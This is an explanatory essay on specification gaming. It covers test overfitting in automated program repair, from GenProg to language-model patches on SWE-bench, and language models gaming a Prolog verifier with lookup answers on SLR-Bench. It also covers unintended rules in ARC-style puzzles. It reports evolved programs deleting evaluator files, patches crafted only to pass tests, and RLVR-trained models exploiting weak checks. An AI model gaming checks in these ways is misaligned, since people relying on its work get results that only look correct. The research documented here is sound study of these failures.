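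The effect may have arisen because the training data also contained the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and about a third included an intention to pass them. If the training signal includes this reasoning, the signal was not entirely correct, so how this case is classified also depends on what counts as the specification. The effect was not universal, since the same data reduced special-casing in two models that had started with high rates of it. Azarbal and colleagues also think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models game their rewards.

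*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) describes a method that generates answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers as if the prompts had permitted misbehaviour. This kept models from learning to write special cases for incorrect tests, even though the tests were still incorrect. So what a model learns from a wrong training signal also depends on how the training uses that signal.

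## What happens when the examples are software tests?

In automated program repair, a tool receives a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and edits the program until every test passes. Each test runs the program on some input and checks the result, so the tests serve as the examples. The tests that pass at the start show which behaviour the tool should keep, and the ones that fail show what is wrong.

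Researchers call the edit a patch. A patch is *plausible* if it makes the program pass every test the tool has, and *correct* if it makes the program do what its developers want on all inputs. A plausible but incorrect patch produces a spurious program, a failure that repair researchers call test overfitting. They have measured it for more than ten years, first in tools that search through possible edits and more recently in language models.

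### Judging patches with separate tests

GenProg, the best-known early tool, imitates evolution. It records which statements the failing tests execute, since the fault probably lies there. It then creates random patches that delete statements or copy in others from elsewhere in the program, where the programmer may have written the same logic correctly. Each patch's score is a weighted count of the tests it passes. GenProg favours high-scoring patches, recombines and mutates them, and stops when one passes every test or time runs out. TrpAutoRepair, which some papers call RSRepair, instead tries single random edits and abandons each one as soon as it fails a test.

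Most early evaluations judged a patch with the same tests that the tool had used to find it. In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues judged patches with separate tests in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected 998 buggy versions of six short C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. The instructor had written one test suite for each program from the assignment's requirements. The researchers generated a second with KLEE, which looked for inputs that would reach every branch of a reference solution.

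The main experiment used the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. Each tool tried to repair each version 20 times with all of the instructor's tests, and 20 times with each of three smaller samples of them. GenProg found a plausible patch for 60 percent of the versions and TrpAutoRepair for 57 percent. The median patch from either tool passed 75 percent of the generated tests, which the tools had not been given. When a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, a patch was at least as likely to break generated tests as to fix them.

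Patches were better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests, although the relationship was weak. GenProg also trims each patch to the smallest version that still works, but trimming did not reduce overfitting. Combining several patches for the same bug by majority vote on each output did not help much either.

The students had worked under similar conditions. After each submission they learned how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not what the tests were. Their final programs also overfitted, and the difference in overfitting between the students and the tools was not statistically significant. The students overfitted even though they had the written requirements as well as the test results.

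### Two patches from the same six tests

One student's program was meant to return the median of three numbers. It failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg tried to repair it with the six generated tests:

| Input | Median |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 |

Of the six tests, the student's program failed only 2, 0, 1. One GenProg patch made the program return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first, unless an earlier check had already returned the first. Only 2, 0, 1 triggers this rule among the six tests, and its third number is the median. But for 6, 2, 8, the patched program returns 8, while the student's version correctly returned 6. The patched program passed all six tests but only five of the instructor's seven, one fewer than the student's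 version.

With a different random seed, GenProg instead added a final line that returns the third number if no other case applies. Smith and colleagues criticize the remaining checks for equal numbers, but if two of the three numbers are equal, that number is the median, so this patch is correct for every input. Both patches pass all six tests, so the test results give GenProg no basis for selecting the correct one.

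### Larger programs

Student programs of about 20 lines might not represent real software. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues (2020) ran four tools on 357 defects from five Java projects. At least one tool found a plausible patch for 106 of them. The researchers could build thorough independent test suites for 71 of these defects, with a median of 648 tests per suite.

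On average, 74.1 percent of the patches failed at least one independent test. The rate ranged from 53.9 percent for SimFix, which reuses similar code from the same project and edit patterns from developers' past fixes, to 86.2 percent for Par, which applies 12 fixed templates. A typical patched program passed about 96 percent of the tests, but the faulty programs had passed 98.3 percent before they were patched. Even when the researchers took each tool's best patch for each defect, 65 percent failed to improve the program, and 28.5 percent broke more tests than they fixed.

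Larger test suites again led to slightly better patches. Higher test coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, made patches very slightly worse. Smith and colleagues had reported that higher coverage improved patches, but they had varied coverage by changing the number of tests. The two studies therefore agree that more tests help, and neither shows that coverage itself helps much. Coverage doesn't measure whether a test checks the result of the code it executes.

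### Repairing programs by deleting code

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the test scripts had checked only whether the program finished with exit code 0, which normally means no error occurred. GenProg had found a correct patch for 2 of the 105 defects.

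For the other 18 defects, GenProg had produced 110 plausible patches, and 104 only deleted functionality. Some removed a line or block of code, and others made a function return early. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, a follow-up from 2016, counted only 5 of the 110 as correct. Deleting code often removes the visible failure, and the tests may not cover the other functionality that was lost. Some of the patches removed safety checks and introduced security vulnerabilities.

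Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much GenProg's search contributed. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Deletion is occasionally the right repair. For example, *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a bug in the programming language PHP where Kali's patch had the same effect as the developers' fix, which also removed the faulty condition.

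Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed the incorrect patches and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It found no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could not express the correct ones. Another repair system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. Better tests could only rule out incorrect patches, just as better examples can only rule out wrong programs when a synthesizer's language lacks the intended one.

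Opad, a later tool that checks patched programs for crashes and memory errors, was also better at rejecting bad patches than at helping to find good ones. It rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches. But when its developers built it into SPR, SPR correctly repaired only one more bug, according to Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*.

### Programs that exploited their evaluator

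*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them. In one, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. A sorting program must also return the same numbers it received, but the tests did not check this.

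In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in a file. Many programs that plainly did not work suddenly received perfect scores. One program had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave a perfect score when there was nothing to compare.

The empty list passed because the check was incomplete, as "fourth element" did in the earlier example. Deleting the files changed the check itself. A small synthesizer for list functions could not do this, because its language has no file operations. GenProg's candidates ran as ordinary programs on the researchers' computers, so a random edit could delete the files. The PHP defects in GenProg's benchmark had a related flaw. Wu and colleagues note that the patched PHP interpreter was used to help judge its own tests.

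Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising. The stories show that such exploits are possible without any understanding of the evaluator, but not how common the exploits are.

### Language models and hidden tests

Most recent work on repair uses SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports, called issues, in 12 Python projects. A language model receives an issue and the project's code and must write a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen, taken from the developers' own fix. Researchers often use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked.

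Because the judging tests are hidden, many systems write their own tests from the issue and use them to choose or improve a patch. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches overfit to such tests on 449 tasks. One system wrote the patches and another wrote a test for each issue. Both systems ran first with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then with GPT-4o, both of which are now well behind the best models.

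| Model | Patches that passed the model-written test | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, after refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

During refinement, the model received the results of the failed attempts and could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. This produced 22 more passing patches for each model, but well over half of them failed the hidden tests. One issue concerned quotation marks that changed from double to single. The model revised its patch to call a text-replacement function three times, a change that served only to pass the test.

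The 22 extra patches came from tasks where the first attempt had failed. These tasks were probably harder, so the higher failure rate after refinement does not prove that refinement causes overfitting. Hiding the test's text from the model did not reliably reduce overfitting. With the least information, Claude produced 14 new passing patches, of which 8 failed the hidden tests, and GPT-4o produced 16, of which 11 failed.

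A model can also use tests that the prompt tells it to ignore. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), language models solved 213 to 230 more programming problems when the prompt included all the tests. The gain was still 211 to 227 problems when the prompt also told them to ignore the tests. These results show that visible tests influenced the code despite the instruction, but they don't measure how many of the programs were wrong on other inputs.

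Some of the failures that Ahmed and colleagues counted may have a different cause from GenProg's. If the model misreads the issue, it can write a wrong test and a wrong patch that agree with each other. The test is then a mistaken example that the intended program would fail. To see what better tests could achieve, the researchers gave the models the developers' own tests for the reported problem. Only 5.8 percent of Claude's passing patches and 11.3 percent of GPT-4o's then failed the tests that remained hidden. Part of this improvement was automatic, because the revealed tests no longer counted as hidden.

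Using tests to repair code improved results on hidden tests, on average across all tasks. In that respect, the language models did better than the tools Smith and colleagues studied.

### Are the solved issues solved?

Hidden tests can be incomplete too. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three systems had produced and that had passed the official tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8 percent) failed.

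They also used a language model to write tests on which a patch and the developers' fix would behave differently. This flagged 260 patches (29.6 percent) as suspicious. A difference does not prove that a patch is wrong, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 by hand. They judged 22 (28.6 percent) certainly incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Most of the uncertain cases depended on details that the issue had not specified.

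The 28.6 percent is a share of the suspicious patches, not of all solved issues. If the sample is representative, about 11 percent of the 877 patches were certainly wrong. The true figure could be higher, since some of the uncertain patches may be wrong and the search for differences may have missed other wrong patches.

One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With a certain setting turned off, SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected ordinary points. The developers corrected the check. The model's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off, so SymPy accepted ordinary points again but also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests did not include such a point.

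Later studies have looked for these errors with stronger tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write subtly wrong versions of the developers' fixes, then write tests to catch the ones that the existing tests missed. They ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, taken from the 30 highest-scoring systems at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8 percent), and the top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

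In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests were at first too strict. They required details of the developers' fix that another correct solution might not share, and the researchers revised or removed them. The official tests also have this problem. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to look for tests that required something the task never mentioned. The models flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests on those tasks, 61 percent of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. Some of those patches may be wrong in other ways, but the result shows that a benchmark can reject correct patches as well as accept incorrect ones.

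Models also struggle to write tests that separate correct patches from incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) pairs 619 tasks with 82,579 candidate patches. Wu and colleagues report that, in the best configuration, the model's tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix in 59 percent of tasks. They also sorted every sampled patch correctly in only 9 percent of tasks. The benchmark used its own tests to label patches as correct or incorrect, so any errors in those tests carry over to this result.

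### The specification and the search

Both generations of repair tools work with tests that check only part of the intended behaviour, but they search for patches very differently. GenProg deletes and copies statements, then counts the tests that pass, while a language model reads the issue and the code and writes new code. Since both return plausible but incorrect patches, the incomplete tests are the obvious common cause. Differences in how often or in what way the tools fail might come from how they search.

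The studies support the claim about a common cause fairly well. The claim also follows from the earlier counting argument, since a finite set of tests always leaves some spurious programs. But incomplete tests only make a wrong patch possible, and the search determines whether the tool returns one. GenProg's two patches for the median program show this, because only the random seed differed between the runs.

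It is much harder to say how far language models have changed the failure rate. The main studies measured different things:

| Study | Tests available during repair | Later check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Instructor's tests | Generated tests | Median patch passed 75% of the tests |
| Motwani and colleagues | Developers' tests | Generated tests | 74.1% of patches failed at least one test |
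| Ahmed and colleagues | One model-written test per issue | Developers' hidden tests | 21.8% and 33.0% of patches failed |
| Wang and colleagues | Official tests hidden | All developers' tests | 7.8% of patches failed |
| Yu and colleagues | Official tests hidden | Strengthened tests | 19.8% of patches failed |

The fall from 74.1 percent to between 21.8 and 33.0 percent may not show progress. A patch run against hundreds of new tests has more chances to fail than one run against a few, and the programs and programming languages also differed. Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and declined to combine their failure rates for similar reasons.

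GenProg had only the program and its tests to specify the problem, while the language models also had a written description. In the studies by Wang and Yu and their colleagues, the systems never saw the official tests, so the wrong patches that those tests failed to catch do not show that a system fitted its answer to them. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn that conclusions from older repair research may not apply to SWE-bench. The distinction would matter less if developers used the same tests as a training reward, since a model could then learn from which patches passed.

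None of these studies compared the two kinds of tool directly, which would mean giving both the same bugs and visible tests, withholding the written description, and judging the patches with the same held-out tests. The closest evidence comes from comparisons within a study. The four Java tools had the same developers' tests, and their failure rates still ranged from 53.9 to 86.2 percent. But each tool patched a somewhat different set of defects, so the search may not explain the whole difference.

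We have better evidence that the search affects the form of the failure. GenProg mostly deleted code, which was one of the few things it could do. Language models can write new code. In the sample that Wang and colleagues inspected, 27 percent of the suspicious patches differed from the developers' fix by changing something extra, and 5 percent by leaving something out. The extra changes were not always mistakes, but they accounted for 8 of the 22 patches that were certainly incorrect.

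## Do language models infer the intended rule or only one that fits?

A language model can state the rule it has inferred from a set of examples, so researchers can read the rule as well as test it. In one study that did this, some models listed the labels of the examples instead of stating a rule. In another, models stated rules that fit the examples but were not the ones the puzzles' designers intended.

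### Trains sorted by a hidden rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues gave language models 1,000 tasks like the earlier one about eastbound and westbound trains. The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) describe in *SLR*. To generate each task, a program picks a hidden rule, such as "the train has a long car", then creates random trains and labels them according to the rule until it has the same number of eastbound and westbound trains. The benchmark has 20 levels, ranging from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five.

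The prompt describes each train's cars and asks for the shortest correct rule in Prolog, a logic programming language. The rule should have the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body", meaning that a train is eastbound if the conditions in the body hold. A judge runs each answer with the facts about the trains and applies the usual test in inductive logic programming, which is whether the rule covers all the positive examples (the eastbound trains) and none of the negative ones (the westbound trains). It does not compare the answer with the hidden rule, because a model could write the same rule in many ways.

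### Answers that list the trains

On some tasks, the models gave lookup answers. GPT-5 mini once wrote that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on up to train 9. This answer passes the judge, although it is not in the form the prompt specified.

On the next task, GPT-5 wrote a single rule in the right form. Under this rule, a train is eastbound if it contains any of the named cars from car0_1 to car10_1. Each of these cars belongs to one particular train, so the rule is also a list of trains.

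Helff and colleagues consider the second form more worrying because it looks like a proper rule. They suggest that training may encourage models to hide what they are doing as well as to exploit the judge. A simpler explanation is that the prompt calls for one rule about a train in general, so a model that had found no pattern but still followed the format would write a rule of this form.

### The renaming test

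To find such answers automatically, Helff and colleagues check each one twice:

1. They check the answer on the original task.
2. They give every train and car a new name, leave the colours, lengths and other attributes as they were, and check the same answer again.

An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The model never sees the renamed task.

In the earlier task with one red car and one blue car, train 0 and train 1 might be renamed t1 and t2. The rule about red cars still works, because t1 has a red car and t2 does not. But the answer "train 0 is eastbound" fails because the task no longer has a train 0.

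The test can't wrongly reject a rule that names no trains or cars. Let Φ be the renaming, B the facts about the trains, H the answer and q a label. Then B and H together imply q exactly when Φ(B) and Φ(H) imply Φ(q), because renaming everything consistently doesn't affect the logic. If H names no objects, Φ(H) is the same as H, so both checks give the same result.

The test needs only the final answer, so outsiders can use it on models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

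### How often models gave lists

Each model answered each task once. The table shows how many tasks each model solved with an answer that still worked after renaming, and how many shortcuts it gave.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Solved with a rule | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 81.8% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 54.8% | 0 | 0 |
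| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 67.8% | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumed | 79.5% | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 47.0% | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 38.5% | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 45.0% | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 11.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Three Ministral-3 models | No | 33.8–47.0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three other OpenAI models | Presumed not | 27.5–59.8% | 0 | 0 |

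GPT-5 gave 4 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 83 at high effort. (The study's text gives 84 for high effort, but its counts by difficulty add up to 83.) None of the models without RLVR gave any shortcuts.

GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts. On the 250 hardest tasks, it found a working rule about 3 percent of the time and gave a shortcut 184 times. Checking only the original labels would have given it a score of about 77 percent on those tasks.

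More than 90 percent of the shortcuts came in the harder half of the benchmark. Helff and colleagues think the models fall back on lists when they can't find the rule. This seems more likely than a preference for short answers. Such a preference can favour a list over a long rule, but at the top level a list has to name 16 trains, while the hidden rule has only five conditions. A model can still write the list without finding any pattern.

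### Training with a weak check and a strong one

Helff and colleagues also ran a training experiment to see whether the check itself could cause this behaviour. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks with RLVR for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy for answers that passed with the original names and the other for answers that passed after renaming, and kept everything else the same.

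In the run with the weak check, the two scores, each out of 10 points, stayed together until about step 250. Then the score with the original names kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to give lists from a weak check, since only the check differed between the runs. But there was only one run of each kind, with one fairly small model and one family of tasks. The experiment also can't show whether GPT-5 nano learned to give lists this way, because OpenAI has not said which tasks and checks it used in training.

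### Is RLVR the cause in released models?

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Their comparison of released models supports this less well than their training experiment does. The comparison includes three OLMo models, whose training is public. Two of them had RLVR and produced no shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, had the same kind of training for longer and produced 13. Longer training could bring out the behaviour, but 13 shortcuts from a single model is little evidence.

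A count of zero also does not rule out failed attempts, because a list that misses one eastbound train fails both checks. In an error analysis of earlier models, the 2025 paper by Helff and colleagues found that about 1 percent of answers were statements about particular objects, and none succeeded. It attributed them mainly to small models that copied facts from the prompt because they could not form a general rule. So a model may name particular trains without having learned that this earns a reward.

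The same research group, AIML-TUDA, has since published the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which covers 56 combinations of model and reasoning effort on the same 1,000 tasks. Thirty of them gave no shortcuts, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.7. Nine gave more than ten, and eight of those were OpenAI models. GPT-5 mini at high effort gave 83 shortcuts, while Gemini 3 Flash gave none and solved slightly more tasks. Among OpenAI's smaller models, o3 Mini gave 140, o4 Mini gave 6 and GPT-5.4 Mini gave none.

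This pattern suggests that the details of a model's training matter more than whether it had RLVR. The leaderboard also weakens the claim that more reasoning leads to more shortcuts, because two models took more shortcuts at medium effort than at low, but fewer at high effort than at medium. GPT-5 nano took 70, 368 and 325 at low, medium and high effort, and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B took 4, 57 and 11. With enough effort, a model may find the real rule on some tasks where it would otherwise have given a list.

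Weak checks don't always make models worse, either. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code models on 250 programming tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The original tests did reward some wrong programs, but these did not become more common over 400 training steps, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. With the main model, the two groups finished only 0.2 percentage points apart on new tasks.

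The models in that study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which may explain part of the difference. The type of weakness may matter too. Listing the trains works on every train task, so a model can learn it as a general habit. The wrong programs that Zhang found each passed because of a gap in the tests for one task, so there may have been no common trick to learn.

### What the renaming test misses

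The renaming test can catch answers that depend on names, but not a wrong rule about attributes. Suppose the hidden rule is "the train has a long car". Train 0 is eastbound and its only car is long and red. Train 1 is westbound and its only car is short and blue.

| Answer | Original names | After renaming | Prediction for a new train with one long, blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has a long car" | Passes | Passes | Eastbound (right) |
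| "It has a red car" | Passes | Passes | Not eastbound (wrong) |
| "Train 0 is eastbound" | Passes | Fails | Not eastbound (wrong) |

The rule about red cars is spurious, but it still passes the renaming test because the test changes the names and not the colours. The percentages of tasks that models solved "with a rule" therefore include any tasks where a wrong rule happened to fit.

On the first five levels, the task generator largely avoids this problem by making each westbound train from a copy of an eastbound one and changing only the attributes that the hidden rule uses. From level 6, it creates the trains independently, so coincidences are possible.

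A rough calculation shows where wrong rules are likely to fit. Suppose there are a million wrong rules, and each has an even chance of being right about any one train. About 1,000,000 / 2⁶ ≈ 16,000 of them would fit the six trains of level 6, but the expected number fitting the 32 trains of level 20 is only 1,000,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.0002. A real rule's results on different trains are not independent, and a rule that closely resembles the hidden one is much more likely to fit them all. Still, wrong rules about attributes should mostly be a problem on the smaller tasks, whereas the lists appeared mostly on the larger ones.

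The test would also miss a list that identified each train by a full description of its cars instead of by name. It would pass both checks but, like any other list, would be useless for predicting the direction of a new train.

### Unintended rules in grid puzzles

The second study used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new test grid. François Chollet introduced puzzles of this kind in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. ConceptARC is a simpler set of 480 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "top and bottom".

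The usual score depends only on whether the test grid is right. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also asked the models to state their rule. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all of which are now well behind the best models. In the main comparison, the models received each grid as rows of digits, with each colour shown as a digit from 0 to 9. The researchers compared the models' rules with rules written in an earlier study by people who saw the grids as images.

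In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number representing their colour, and remove the first two. This happened to work for all the example pairs, but it gave the wrong output for the test grid.

In another puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that appeared least often and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule also fit the examples and gave the right test grid, but the digits were arbitrary labels for colours, so their numerical order should not have mattered.

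The researchers classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect. The table shows the breakdown for rules behind correct test grids.

| Solver | Test grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
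| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent for people. The main uncertainty is the 19 percent of human rules that the researchers could not classify because they were unclear or did not answer the question. Leaving these out raises the human figure to about 9 percent. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be about 26 percent, nearly the same as for o3. That seems unlikely, but the gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

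People also had an advantage because they saw pictures. A model that reads colours as digits has a reason to consider their numerical order, but someone looking at coloured shapes does not. As with the synthesizers discussed earlier, the format affects which rules are easy to express. Nobody has tested whether people would find the same odd rules if they worked from digits.

A model might not have used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues checked whether each output grid matched its stated rule. On the text puzzles, the grid matched the rule in 98 percent of o3's answers and more than 90 percent of the other models'. So the rules describe the outputs well, but this doesn't prove that they describe how the models produced them.

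### How much a test grid reveals

Unintended rules that fit all the examples were even more common when o3 got the test grid wrong, making up 52 percent of its rules. Across right and wrong grids together, o3 gave such a rule on about 28 percent of the puzzles. It got the test grid right on about 55 percent of those, compared with 96 percent when it gave the intended rule. A single held-out test therefore exposed fewer than half of the unintended rules.

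The score can also underestimate how often a model infers the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it gave the intended rule in 40 percent of cases but produced the right grid in only 29 percent. It often misread the size of a grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found a similarly loose connection between rules and results in text-based games. Models that were better at stating a game's rules also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. The correlation may be lower for models because they sometimes succeed by looking back at similar examples without working out the rule.

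The same model can also find different rules for the same puzzle. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids. For o3, the rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54 percent of cases, although the overall share of each group was stable. As with the retrained image classifiers discussed earlier, this variation suggests that the examples allow more than one answer.

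In a preliminary experiment on the original ARC puzzles and a harder successor, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that represent colours with symbols such as "?" and "&". This is a little like renaming the trains, since only the labels change. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original puzzles fell from 77 and 81 percent in two runs to 63 and 67 percent. On the harder set it fell from about 23 percent to 17 and 13 percent. Beger and colleagues suspect that models have become too used to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. But the model had to solve each puzzle again in the new format, so the drop could also mean that the symbols were harder for it to process.

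### Ten test grids for each puzzle

If many wrong rules can pass a single test grid, using more test grids should rule out more of them. For *CONCEPTARC AT SCALE*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator for puzzles of this type and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with three example pairs and ten test grids. They reviewed every puzzle by hand to make sure that the examples pointed clearly to one rule. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the results do not cover the strongest systems.

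The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the test grids right. It got at least one of a puzzle's ten test grids right for 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 percent, so for about 70 percent it got some right and others wrong.

A spurious rule would produce this pattern if it agreed with the intended rule on some grids but not on others. Mistakes in applying the intended rule could produce it too. A model that inferred the intended rule but misapplied it on one grid in ten would get all ten grids right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Mondorf and colleagues did not classify the models' stated rules, so their results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

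Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain most of the failures. Between them, the models solved all ten grids in 69 percent of the puzzles, so those grids were at least solvable.

An experiment with a much smaller model gives some support to the idea that three examples were too few. Mondorf and colleagues trained a model with 18 million parameters from scratch on the example pairs. With three pairs per puzzle, it got 18 percent of the test grids right and solved 2 percent of the puzzles completely. With 24 pairs per puzzle, these figures rose to 77 and 58 percent, better than any of the large models had done with three. The extra pairs would have ruled out many wrong rules, but they also provided eight times as much training data, which probably helped in other ways.

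The researchers also measured how often two puzzles of the same type were closer together in a model's internal representation than two of different types, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73 percent when they grouped puzzles by operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, and 64.5 percent when they grouped them by the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside". Perhaps models tend to represent different similarities between puzzles than the ones designers have in mind, although the study does not show that the models use these representations to find their answers.

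### Exploiting the check and misreading the examples

Lists of trains and unintended grid rules both fit the examples, but they probably have different causes. A list names the eastbound trains without identifying what they have in common, and it succeeds only because the judge accepts it. In the training experiment, a better judge kept the model from learning to produce such lists.

The unintended grid rules are theories about what the examples share. The usual scoring ignores the stated rule, so a model gains nothing by giving an odd one. An odd rule often hurts its score, as when o3's rules fit the examples but produced the wrong test grid. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) reports a similar pattern in games where models try to discover a hidden rule. For nearly all the models, guesses that partly overlapped with the right rule were more common in the games they failed, and for GPT-5.2-Chat the share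 of such guesses was 27 percentage points higher.

More examples would help only with the grid rules. A rule that depends on the order of colour codes fits by coincidence, so a single example that breaks the coincidence rules it out, but a list can still fit new examples if more names are added to it.

Unintended rules are not always easy to distinguish from learned exploits. Some of the grid rules that Beger and colleagues collected treated each example pair as a separate case, much as a lookup answer does, even though the scoring did not favour this because the test grid was always new. So an answer that resembles a list does not by itself show that a model has learned to exploit a check. Training may also have contributed to the unintended grid rules, if models learned from earlier ARC puzzles that patterns in the digits often lead to the right grid.

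## How does training a neural network differ from searching through programs?

A synthesizer and a language model can both produce a rule that fits the examples but is wrong, though they find it in different ways. A synthesizer goes through explicit programs in an order its designer chose. Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its outputs, and nobody writes down which functions training should favor. Only some conclusions about program search therefore apply to trained models.

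### One example, searched and trained

Given only the example [3,1,2] → 3, the earlier search for a program that returns the largest number in a list stopped at first(x), because first(x) comes before length(x) alphabetically.

Now suppose we train a very small model on the same example. It has two weights, u and v, and predicts

u · (first element) + v · (length)

This is "return the first element" when u = 1 and v = 0, and "return the length" when u = 0 and v = 1. Training starts at u = v = 0 and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a small change to the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Since the first element and the length are both 3, the two weights always change by the same amount. If the error is the squared difference from 3 and the step size is 0.01, both weights are 0.18 after one step and the prediction is 1.08. After ten steps the prediction is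 about 2.97, and it keeps getting closer to 3 without reaching it.

The weights approach 0.5 each, so the model learns to average the first element and the length. No program in the synthesizer's list does this. For [1,5] the model would return 1.5.

A program either fits an example or doesn't, so a failed candidate often gives an enumerator little guidance about what to try next. A model with adjustable weights can be nearly right, and the remaining error indicates which way to adjust them. The result also depends on the starting weights. If training had started at u = 1 and v = 0, the error would already have been zero and the model would have kept returning the first element.

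Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent that starts at zero approaches the pair closest to zero. Nobody wrote this preference into the model. The synthesizer's alphabetical order is equally arbitrary, but anyone can look it up.

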